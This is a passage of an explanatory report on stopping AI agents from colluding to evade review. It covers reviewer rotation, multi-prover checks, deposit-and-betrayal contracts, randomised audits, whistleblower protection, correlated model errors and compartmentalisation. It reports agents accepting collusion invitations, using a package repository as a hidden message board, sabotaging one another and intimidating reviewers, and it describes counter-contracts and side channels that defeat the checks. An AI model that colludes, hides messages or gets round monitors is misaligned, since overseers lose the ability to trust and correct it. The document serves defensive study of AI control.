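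Rotation can also expose a fraud that is already under way. Someone hiding missing money often has to keep adjusting the accounts, and a replacement may notice. ACFE found that organisations with job rotation or compulsory holidays had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for those without, and discovered frauds after 8 months instead of 12. This is weak evidence that rotation caused the difference, because all 18 controls ACFE examined were associated with lower losses, and organisations that use one probably use several. Still, frauds by people who refused to take holidays had a median loss of $250,000, compared with $104,000 overall.

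### When every replacement is a copy

Replacing a reviewer with a new session of the same model provides a clean record, but not the different loyalties and habits that a new human inspector would also bring. Whether a clean record is enough depends on why the last reviewer kept quiet.

If the reviewer kept quiet to return a favour, replacing it with a copy works, because the copy has no favour to return. If it kept quiet because its score depended on the number of changes it approved, the copy will do the same until the company changes how it scores reviewers. And if the model has a hidden aim that it shares with the worker, the copy will have that aim too, so replacing the reviewer won't help, however often the company does it.

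Some models fall between these cases, sometimes agreeing to collude and sometimes refusing. In Mohsin and Rahman's experiment with a single model, about 76% of the agents that received an invitation to collude accepted it. If one reviewer handles ten changes and keeps colluding once it has accepted, there is a 76% chance that all ten reviews are corrupt. If the company uses a new copy of the model for each change, and each copy decides independently, the chance falls to about 6%.

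In both cases, an average of 7.6 out of 10 reviews are corrupt. Rotation among copies brings in an honest reviewer sooner, after about four changes on average, but it doesn't make the reviewers more honest. Rotation helps the company only if a reviewer that refuses also reports the invitation and the company then rechecks the changes that earlier copies approved. Without that recheck, rotation would leave most of the bad changes in the live program.

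The company has to change the model to change the reviewers' aims as well as their memories. Idowu and colleagues recommend rotating model versions as well as partners, and using models that differ in design, training and developer. They cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which more agents and more varied models reduced collusion among language model agents. A new version from the same developer is probably a weaker safeguard than another developer's model, since it may share much of its predecessor's training. Different models may also make different honest mistakes, which is a separate reason to mix them.

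Idowu and colleagues would also keep the people who train agents for performance away from the settings that control when an alarm about collusion is raised. Otherwise, a team under pressure to deliver could make the alarms less sensitive, and the reviewers' independence would depend on that team choosing not to.

A company with only one model good enough to review difficult code can still require a second approval from something other than a copy of that model. A weaker model from another developer could run tests that the company wrote, and a person could examine the few changes that affect how customers pay. Neither would catch everything the strong model could. But if a worker took a shortcut and its copy agreed to approve it, the shortcut would still have to pass a check that the copy couldn't influence.

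## Cross-checking agents that cannot talk to each other

Police question suspects in separate rooms even when the suspects have rehearsed a joint alibi, because they can't prepare for every question and neither knows what the other has been asked. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) used this comparison to introduce a kind of proof in which a checker with little computing power can catch liars that have far more. A principal could try the same approach on a worker and a reviewer that agreed on a false story beforehand.

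### What a second prover adds

In an interactive proof, a *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* that a claim is true. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier can toss coins but must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. It must accept a true claim from an honest prover at least two thirds of the time, and may accept a false claim at most one third of the time, whatever the prover does. Repeating the procedure can make both errors as rare as needed.

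Even a single prover can use this method to prove claims too large for the verifier to check directly. Suppose it claims that a logical formula with 100 yes-or-no variables has no solution. The verifier can't try all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but it can turn the claim into a statement that a sum of 2¹⁰⁰ terms equals zero. The prover describes how the sum depends on one variable, the verifier replaces that variable with a random number, and they repeat this for each remaining variable. A prover that starts with a false total almost always has to make another false claim at each step. At the end no variables remain, so the verifier can check the last claim by ordinary arithmetic.

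A single prover can prove exactly the claims in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Ben-Or and colleagues added a second prover. The two can agree on any strategy in advance, but once the questions start, they can't exchange messages or see each other's conversation with the verifier. In 1988, it was still an open problem whether adding the second prover let the verifier check more claims.

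Three years later, Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that two provers can prove everything in NEXP. This class contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution may be exponentially long. For example, a short program might describe a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points, and the provers might claim that the network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour. The colouring would be too long to store or read, but the verifier can check the claim by asking short questions about it. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

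The extra power comes from forcing the provers to be consistent. A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard, whereas a written document is fixed before anyone reads it. To hold the provers to fixed answers, the verifier asks one prover all its questions, then asks the other prover one of those questions, chosen at random, and checks that the answers match. The second prover doesn't know the rest of the questions, so it can't know how the first adapted its answers.

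Spot checks could still miss a single false entry in a huge document. Babai and colleagues therefore have the provers encode the document as a low-degree polynomial, so that changing one entry changes nearly all the answers. Two different polynomials of degree 3 in one variable agree at no more than three points, so if the verifier can ask about 1,000 points, the polynomials differ at 997 or more of them. Adding a third prover would not make more claims provable, whereas each extra auditor in the poker mechanism made honesty cheaper.

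### Three colours for four points

Suppose there are four points and an edge joins every pair, making six edges. Two provers claim to have coloured the points with three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. This is impossible, because two of the four points must share a colour and every pair is joined.

In each round, the verifier picks an edge at random and asks the first prover for the colours of its two ends. It then picks one of those ends at random and asks the second prover for the colour of that end only. The provers fail if the first gives both ends the same colour or if the two disagree about the end they were both asked about.

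The second prover is asked about only one point, so the best it can do is follow a table, prepared with its partner, that assigns a colour to each of the four points. Two points in that table have the same colour, and the verifier picks the edge between them one time in six. If the first prover follows the table, the verifier sees two matching colours. If it changes one of them, there is an even chance that the verifier asks the second prover about the changed point and gets a different answer. Each round therefore exposes the provers with probability at least 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12.

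After 50 rounds, the provers have at most a (11/12)⁵⁰ chance, or about 1.3%, of having escaped detection. They can use a new table in every round. According to Babai and colleagues, this type of check works even if the provers talk between rounds, so they need to be isolated only from the first question of a round to the last answer.

A single prover that answers both questions always passes, because it can name different colours for the two ends of the edge and then repeat the matching colour when the verifier asks about one end. Asking one agent the same thing twice therefore proves little if it remembers the first question.

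The argument from copies does not weaken this method, which already assumes that the provers have agreed on the best strategy there is.

The method needs a claim that the verifier can break down into questions with checkable answers, such as "this colouring has no clashes". "This repair to the payment service is adequate" does not qualify unless somebody defines "adequate" precisely. The method is also worth using only when the answer is too long to read. With four points, the verifier could ask for the whole colouring.

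The questions also have to stay secret. If the second prover learns which edge the first one was asked about, the pair can pass as easily as a single prover. The timing of a question could also carry information, so Babai and colleagues suggest fixing the order and time of every message in advance. A company would have to close other channels too, and it could easily miss one, as shown by the OpenAI agents that turned a package repository into a message board.

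Language models also make mistakes, unlike the theory's provers. If honest agents contradict each other by accident in 1% of rounds, a verifier that rejects them at the first contradiction will reject them 39% of the time over 50 rounds. The verifier would have to tolerate a few contradictions and ask more questions to compensate.

### Paying one agent to betray the other

Most work that companies give to agents comes with no such proof. A simpler check is to give two agents the same task and compare their answers, but this fails if they agree on the same wrong one. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, designed contracts to prevent this when a client hires two cloud-computing providers. They ruled out hiring three because the client would lose the savings from moving to the cloud. Cryptographic proofs would have cost even more, typically a thousand to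 a billion times as much as the computation itself.

Suppose a company wants a list of every customer it charged twice last year. There is only one correct list. The company offers two agents 10 points each, and the work costs each agent 6. Each agent puts down a deposit of 40. If their lists match, the company pays them and returns the deposits. If the lists differ, a trusted third party redoes the work for a fee of 25. An agent with a wrong list loses its deposit, and an agent with the right list gets its pay plus the 15 points left from its partner's deposit after the fee.

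| | Partner does the work | Partner sends the agreed false list |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does the work | 4 | 19 |
| Agent sends the agreed false list | −40 | 10 |

Both agents earn more if they collude than if they both do the work, but each earns even more by betraying a partner that keeps to the deal. Doing the work pays more than colluding, whatever the partner does, as long as the deposit exceeds the cost of the work plus the third party's fee, which total 31 here.

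The agents can escape this trap if they can bind each other to a deal. Dong and colleagues wrote the counter-contract themselves, as a program on a blockchain that holds the agents' money and pays it out automatically. The ringleader offers its partner a bribe of 3 points, and each agent deposits another 60, which it forfeits to the other if it breaks the deal. The ringleader now expects 7 points from colluding and its partner 13. If the partner betrayed the ringleader, it would still get 19 points from the company but lose its 60-point deposit. With any deposit above 56, each agent does best by keeping the deal, whatever the other does.

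Dong and colleagues have the company grant immunity to the first agent that reports the deal, because the agents could respond to a larger reward for honesty by raising their deposits. The informer signs the collusive contract and sends the false list as promised, so it owes its partner nothing, but it also secretly gives the company the correct list. The third party then redoes the work, and both agents lose their original deposits. The company compensates the informer and adds a reward, so the informer ends up with 22 points instead of the 13 it would get for staying loyal. The ringleader loses 43, so an agent that foresees this will not propose a deal.

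Even when someone uses the scheme, the company pays only 10 points, the same as one ordinary wage, because the ringleader's deposit covers the fee and the reward. Two agents who staged a plot and reported it would lose 21 points between them, whereas honest work would earn them 8. An agent that invents a plot loses a further deposit equal to the third party's fee.

The agents could make loyalty pay better than informing again by adding another counter-contract, under which both forfeit their 60 points whenever the third party steps in. An informer would then end up with −38. Dong and colleagues argue that another counter-contract would be pointless, because once the third party has redone the work, an agent's payment depends only on its own conduct, but that is true only of the company's payments. The company could respond by having the third party redo some tasks at random, so that colluders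 would risk their deposits even if neither informed on the other.

The contracts also rest on assumptions that many AI agents don't meet. The agents must care about the points and have enough of them to lose. They must deal with each other only once, and no outsider may reward them for a false answer. If each agent also gained 50 points from the false list, the deposit would have to exceed 81 instead of 31. The task must also have one correct answer that someone else can reproduce. The list of customers fits this requirement better than the repair itself, because two good repairs would rarely match line by line. If both agents make the same honest mistake, their lists match and the company accepts them.

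### Outside auditors and protected reports

A trusted third party costs too much to use every time. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, study a similar problem for shareholders, who can use internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, or external auditors, who are honest but expensive. A company with AI agents could use its ordinary reviewers for everything and have a person, or another developer's model, check some of their approvals. The company itself would have to appoint this outside auditor, for the same reasons that it should appoint the reviewers.

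Suppose an inside reviewer finds that a worker took a shortcut. If the reviewer reports it, the worker loses 10 points and the reviewer earns 4. The outside auditor checks a share *q* of approvals, and if it finds a hidden shortcut, the worker and the reviewer each lose 10. Compared with reporting, staying silent leaves the worker better off by 10(1 − *q*) points on average and the reviewer worse off by 4 + 10*q*. Once *q* reaches 30%, the worker's gain no longer exceeds the reviewer's loss, so they have nothing to gain from a deal.

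If the company doubles the worker's penalty to 20, the worker can offer more for silence, and *q* has to rise to 53%. Kofman and Lawarree find the same effect in their model, where a harsher punishment raises the bribe that the manager may offer and so makes collusion more expensive to prevent. The harshest penalty is therefore not the best one, although a larger penalty makes shortcuts less tempting to begin with. Kofman and Lawarree also find that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

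Reports from agents inside the hierarchy can help an outside auditor decide where to look, unless the threat of punishment deters those agents from reporting. An orchestrator might punish a reviewer for reporting it by giving the reviewer poor ratings or no more work. *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2013) shows that in such cases the principal should make its response to reports less predictable. If the principal investigates only after a report, the orchestrator can infer from any investigation that the reviewer reported it.

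In the paper's example, the orchestrator gains 3 from misconduct. An investigation makes it lose 10 if it is guilty and 4 if it is innocent. When a guilty orchestrator is investigated, a reviewer gains 3 if it reported it and 1 if it kept quiet. The orchestrator loses 5 for each unit of punishment it inflicts on the reviewer.

Suppose the company investigates 35% of the orchestrators that reviewers report and 1% of the others. A guilty orchestrator can silence its reviewer by threatening to punish it by about 3 units after any investigation. The orchestrator loses almost nothing by making this threat, because it is rarely investigated when the reviewer stays silent. It keeps about 2.7 of the 3 points it gains.

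If the company also investigates 12% of the orchestrators that nobody has reported, an investigation no longer proves that the reviewer talked, and more of the punishment would fall on reviewers whatever they said. To keep its reviewer quiet, the orchestrator then has to threaten a punishment of about 4 units. It also has to carry out the threat after 12% of silences, losing 20 each time. Misconduct is no longer worthwhile, with or without threats. The drawback is that the company investigates some innocent orchestrators and does not investigate 65% of those that reviewers report.

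Chassang and Padró i Miquel give an example from Britain, where the regulator of company accounts used to investigate only after complaints. In 2005 it began to examine many firms whether or not anyone had complained, and complaints rose from about 4 a year to about 50. A firm's own auditor could now complain without an investigation revealing that it had done so. They call this an anecdote because accounting standards changed during the same period.

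A leaked log could still identify an informer. To prevent this, the company can let each reviewer choose between two lotteries, one with a 35% chance of triggering an investigation and one with a 12% chance, and record only the result. Nobody who reads the log can tell which lottery a reviewer chose, but the company can still estimate how many reviewers are reporting problems. If 20% of the lotteries trigger an investigation, about a third of reviewers chose the 35% lottery.

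A lack of reports may mean that nothing is wrong or that threats are keeping reviewers silent. To find out which, the company can raise both rates by the same factor. An investigation is then just as informative to the orchestrator as before, so any change in reports must come from a change in the orchestrator's behavior. If doubling both rates cuts the share of reviewers that report from 40% to 10%, at least 30% of orchestrators were misbehaving under the old rates, and at least 30% are honest under the new ones.

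### How often different models make the same mistake

Cross-checking also fails when honest reviewers miss the same faults. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fault with probability *p* = 0.05, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The probability that both reviewers miss a fault is 0.0025 if they are independent and 0.01675 if ρ is 0.3. Adding an independent second reviewer would cut missed faults to a twentieth, but adding one with ρ of 0.3 cuts them only to about a third.

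For a larger panel of *n* reviewers with an average correlation of ρ, statisticians calculate an effective number of reviewers, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). This is the number of independent reviewers whose average error rate would be equally informative. As *n* grows, it rises toward 1/ρ, so a panel with an average correlation of 0.3 is never worth more than about 3.3 independent reviewers.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while the same calculation gave 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators across three sets of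 sentences.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even stronger correlations when models forecast events, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range of correlations for human forecasters.

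| Source | Models | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine, from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading models and five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

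Buying models from different companies is therefore weak protection. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own models. The correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07. Yet the majority vote of a panel that mixed leading and small models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the vote of the three leading models, because the small models made many more mistakes.

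*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found the same pattern on a larger scale, comparing more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guesses would have matched only a third of the time. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they had different makers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

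Similarity also makes reviewers lenient. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how far two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. Nine models then marked the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. A company should therefore compare a reviewer's mistakes with the worker's before choosing it, because knowing who made each model reveals little about how similar their mistakes are.

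Programs that agents write separately can also share errors. In 1986, Knight and Leveson found that programmers who worked separately from one specification often made errors on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to ambiguous specifications and to programmers' similar habits of design and reasoning. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the same specification for a missile-defence program. They ran 48 programs, written by five agent systems in three programming languages, on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of them, compared with an expected 115 if failures were independent.

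Many of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs drew the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent system or the programming language did not remove the overlap. Even so, when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. Voting corrected a mistake when only one of the three programs made it, but not when two shared it.

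A majority vote is often the wrong way to combine reviews, though. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which one. When a reviewer produces a failing test, a company can check the result by running the test. It should act on a proven fault even if every other reviewer approved the change.

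The company can measure the correlation between its reviewers' misses by planting faults and counting how many both reviewers miss. With 1,000 planted faults and a miss rate of 5%, it should expect two or three joint misses if the reviewers are independent and about 17 if the correlation is 0.3. With only 100 faults, it would expect fewer than two joint misses in either case, too few to tell the difference. The faults should resemble the ones workers actually make, and the company should repeat the test whenever it changes either model. A low correlation means the reviewers have different blind spots, but they might still agree to hide a fault that both can see.

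## What compartmentalization costs in capability

Isolated questioning, secret payments and reviewers without memories all work by withholding information from an agent. *Compartmentalization* means giving each agent only the information its part of the task requires. It differs from separation of duties, which limits what each agent does. Keeping pay secret has almost no effect on honest agents' work, because a worker can repair code without knowing what the reviewer earns. Most other secrets withhold information that an honest agent could have used.

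### What a company can withhold

A company could hide a task's purpose, for example by telling the worker only that two identical requests within a minute should count as one, without mentioning payments. The worker then can't easily tell what a bad change would be worth, and copies with a shared aim can't tell whether the task serves that aim. But a customer may want two identical train tickets. A worker that knows about payments might think of that, while one that doesn't will delete the second purchase. The code will probably reveal its purpose anyway, so the company may gain little secrecy.

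Hiding the agents' work from each other makes collusion harder. A reviewer that can't read the worker's notes can't match its report to the worker's story, and neither agent can confirm that the other kept a deal. But honest agents lose more from this than colluding ones. Suppose the worker's fix recognises a repeated payment by its request number, while a second worker, unable to see that fix, changes the app so that every retry gets a new number. Each change passes its own tests, but together they bring back the double charges. Other workers may write routines that already exist, and the reviewer has to work out which input caused the fault without the worker's notes.

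Removing all overlap between agents' information also makes lies harder to catch. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent relied on reports from four scouts to make decisions such as which route to take. Each scout saw part of the truth, the parts overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent could identify the liar only because the liar's reports eventually contradicted honest ones. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Without overlap, even Mythos 5 could not have checked the scouts' reports against each other.

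Hiding identities reduces capability much less. A reviewer can test code without knowing who wrote it. It then can't easily return a favour to a particular worker or punish one that reported it. But the company can't have reviewers look harder at a worker with a history of shortcuts unless it passes on that history without the name. Agents may also still recognise each other's messages, as Kaushik and colleagues found.

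A company that hides past dealings by starting a new reviewer for each change also loses what the last reviewer learned about the code. A shared file of notes can restore most of that knowledge, but the company has to check that agents aren't using the file to leave each other messages.

Cutting off contact stops agents from negotiating, including over secret channels like those in *Colosseum*, but they can still coordinate through what they can both observe. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, competing sellers with no direct channel used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny.

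Honest agents can get in each other's way when they have no contact. When Anthropic asked agents to share a computer system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. In another experiment, three agents each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Some then left messages and agreed to a truce, as Mythos 5 agents did in 98% of runs.

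### What happens when companies divide the work

In June 2025, Anthropic and Cognition published advice that seemed to conflict. Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends out workers to search at the same time, each with its own context window. ZenML's *building production multi agent research systems with claude* reports that the system beat a single agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, argued for keeping the context together. LangChain's *how and when to build multi agent systems* explains that Cognition used simple examples to show that dividing a task makes it harder to give every agent the context it needs. The two workers with incompatible ideas about request numbers have this problem.

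The two companies disagreed less than it seemed. Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* quotes Anthropic as saying that its approach suited tasks that agents can do in parallel, and that most coding offers fewer of these than research does. A single agent also used about 4 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as a chat, and a team used about 15 times as many. Token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the team's advantage may have come from using nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

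A fairer comparison gives both sides the same budget, as *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did for 260 combinations of model, task and team design. In one design, workers debated freely with each other. In another, they exchanged messages only with an orchestrator. In a third, they had no contact, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. The percentages below are average success rates, some calculated from the reported changes relative to a single agent.

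| Task | One agent | Workers confer freely | Workers talk only to an orchestrator | Workers have no contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 61% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 62% | 56% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | 33% | 28% | 17% |

The first two columns show the effect of dividing the work when nobody withholds anything. Splitting the work helped a great deal in financial analysis, where agents could look into regulations, news and company filings at once. It hurt badly in the planning game, where a single agent looks up a recipe, moves the ingredients and finishes. Teams used up their budget discussing those three steps.

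The last three columns give a rough idea of how restricting information affects success once the work is already split. Cutting all contact between workers lowered success by 6 to 16 points. But when an orchestrator could pass on what the workers needed, success was within 5 points of free discussion on all four tasks, and slightly higher in financial analysis. This is encouraging for a company that wants to keep its workers apart, but the orchestrator then sees everything, so any collusion that includes it bypasses the compartments.

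These differences probably overstate how much secrecy hurts performance. Workers in a debate can share facts and correct each other's mistakes, and the design without contact prevented both. The pattern also didn't hold on every task. On command-line tasks, isolated workers did 2% better than one agent, while teams with an orchestrator did 19% worse. In software repair, every team design did 2% to 15% worse than one agent. Those two tests used only 20 problems for each combination, so small differences are weak evidence.

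The study also found that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. Its strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models pass that threshold on many more tasks. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) fits this trend, reporting that in several companies' systems, a single agent that loaded instructions as it needed them often beat a team of specialists on quality, usually at a lower cost. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports one reason from the same advice, which is that agents hand over work as summaries, and these lose detail. Anthropic doesn't name the companies, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled test. Anthropic still recommends separate agents for verification and for giving different permissions to different parts of a job, which are the main reasons for having a reviewer.

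Coding remains difficult to divide. *CooperBench* (2026) compared two agents adding one feature each to the same program with one agent adding both, and reports that the pairs did worse with every model. Success also fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. A company that already divides its coding among several agents has already taken much of this loss, so it should compare compartments with its current team rather than with a single agent.

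### What happens when agents hold different facts

Few experiments vary who knows what while keeping the task the same. The clearest of them use *hidden profiles*, a method from social psychology in which the facts everyone knows point to the wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what each member knows privately.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose a place of safety. All four know that two towns have good shelter and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. One agent also knows that the river is almost up to the bridge to the first town, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a truck was heading for the tunnel to the second town, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped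 the truck. Together, these facts rule out both towns and leave the hill, which is still reachable by a driveway.

Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The agents could use a fact once somebody mentioned it, but they rarely asked what others knew. People have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 39% after discussion and 60% when everyone had all the facts. GPT-4.1 scored 23% and 73%.

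This test is close to a worst case for compartments, because the researchers deliberately made the shared facts misleading and didn't tell agents that their information differed. A company can tell its agents this, and Li, Naito and Shirado found that a simple set of rules for discussion helped considerably. Newer models also do better. In Anthropic's version, which had two options to choose from, most models scored between 17% and 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, Mythos 5, scored about 85%, compared with nearly 100% when one agent had all the facts.

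Isolation reduces capability less when agents don't depend on each other. Anthropic compared agents searching separately for security flaws with 45 agents that shared a forum. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the group found were in places the separate agents weren't told to search. In the area both searched, the two methods found roughly as many flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so a company could find more by using isolated agents alongside a group.

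A company can also separate agents from the outside world while letting them share what they know about the job. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own sandbox with no internet access, and all of them used one database to claim tasks and share notes. Early attempts at a previous version had failed because agents lost track of the project. The new team started with 47 results from that version, so the database wasn't the only reason it succeeded. Colluding agents could also use such a database to pass messages, as OpenAI's agents did with the package repository, but here the company owned the database and a monitor reviewed every agent's actions.

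Agents may fail to use information they have access to. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), agents acting for different people placed group food orders. Blocking orders until the agents had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did. A company should check for unread messages before it blames a failure on compartmentalization.

### The hijackers the FBI wasn't looking for

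The best-known human case of harmful compartmentalization preceded the attacks of 11 September 2001. In January 2000, the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia and learned that he had a US visa. By March, it knew that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA didn't get the two men onto a watchlist until late August 2001. Less than three weeks later, they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

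Compartmentalization limited even the search for the two men in those last weeks. An FBI analyst told an experienced criminal investigator that he couldn't take part because the lead came from intelligence. The Commission concluded in its 2004 report that she had misunderstood the rules, which would have let him join. The two men had used their real names in the United States, and the Commission thought a larger and different search might have found them.

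The Commission objected that "need to know" assumes somebody can tell in advance who will need a fact. An orchestrator that decides what each worker sees has to predict this too. The Commission also noticed that officials could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. A company that penalises its orchestrator for leaks but not for missed dependencies would create the same bias against sharing.

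There were good reasons for secrecy too. The barrier between intelligence and criminal investigators existed partly to stop prosecutors from using intelligence warrants to get around the stricter rules for criminal ones. Secrecy also protects against insiders. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent arrested seven months before the attacks, had spied for Moscow on and off for more than twenty years, and he searched the bureau's files for signs that it suspected him. In 2010, the army analyst Chelsea Manning leaked about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that many thousands of people could use. After a disaster, investigators can list the facts that somebody should have shared, but they can't list the disasters that secrecy prevented. The case is therefore good evidence that compartments can do great harm, but poor evidence about how often their benefits outweigh it.

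### Permissions that grow and shrink with the task

Fixed limits handle this trade-off crudely. Jing's sandbox, for example, stopped most of the remaining attacks but also blocked 11% of ordinary tasks. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent's task, and therefore the permissions it should have, may change while the agent works. Erasing the agent's context before each change is secure, but the agent then forgets what it was doing.

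In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, suggested that intelligence staff could pay for access to secrets with tokens, spending more on riskier documents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) adapts the idea for AI agents. An agent starts with a small set of permissions, the *baseline*, and can borrow more from a larger set its owner has approved, the *envelope*. A *ceiling* rules out certain combinations. For example, no session may combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out.

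The agent pays for borrowed permissions by the minute, from a budget that refills over time. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price per minute is

*w*/(1 − φ)

where *w* is the total weight of the borrowed permissions and φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. An agent that has seen untrusted text has one of the three forbidden ingredients, so reading a file costs 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 units a minute. If it also borrows the right to write to a public project, the weight rises to 4 and φ to two thirds, so the price is 12. Every loan expires, after 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

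In a simulated example, an agent reads code for six minutes to find a fault, then borrows the right to change it for another six. It is charged 93 units, including the surcharge. If it had borrowed both rights for 20 minutes from the start, the charge would have been 240. In a second example, an attacker's hidden instruction makes an agent collect private code and try to publish it. The agent gets access to eight private projects before its budget runs out, but the ceiling stops it from publishing anything. The ceiling still applies after the agent gives up its access, because the agent may remember what it read.

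In the payment service, the scheme could let a reviewer start with the code and the specification, record its findings, and then get temporary access to the worker's notes. The reviewer would get the context it needs, and the company would have findings the reviewer made without knowing the worker's account. This only helps if the two agents couldn't agree on an account beforehand.

The scheme has a serious gap in preventing collusion. An agent shares a budget and a ceiling with any agents it starts, but not with unrelated agents. One colluder could read sensitive data and pass it to an unrelated agent that is allowed to send data out. Parkinson and colleagues leave open how the limits should work across chains of agents. To close the gap, a company would have to apply the ceiling to every group of agents that can exchange information, much as it counts the smallest group that can release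 a bad change.

It is also unclear whether agents would respond to the prices. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples to illustrate the idea and haven't tested it on real agents. The ceiling and the budget would hold even if agents ignored the prices, as long as agents have no other route to the same files. These two limits are therefore more dependable than asking a person to approve each request. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's requests.

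### When compartments are worth their cost

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a task is worth 100 to the company, and its agents succeed 90% of the time when they share everything. Compartments cut success to 84% and add 2 in computing, so they cost 6 + 2 = 8 per task. They also cut the chance of harmful collusion from 0.6% to 0.1%. If *H* is the harm that collusion does, compartments save 0.005*H* per task on average. They are worth their cost when

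*H* > 8/0.005 = 1,600

or 16 times the value of the task. A bad repair to a payment service could easily do that much harm, while a badly formatted report could not. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Harm at which compartments break even |
|---|---|
| None | 1,600 |
| Success falls only to 89% | 600 |
| Success falls to 75% | 3,400 |
| Collusion falls only to 0.5% | 8,000 |
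| Collusion is ten times rarer with and without compartments | 16,000 |
| Collusion is ten times more common with and without compartments | 160 |
| One in 20 of the extra failures does as much harm as collusion | 4,000 |

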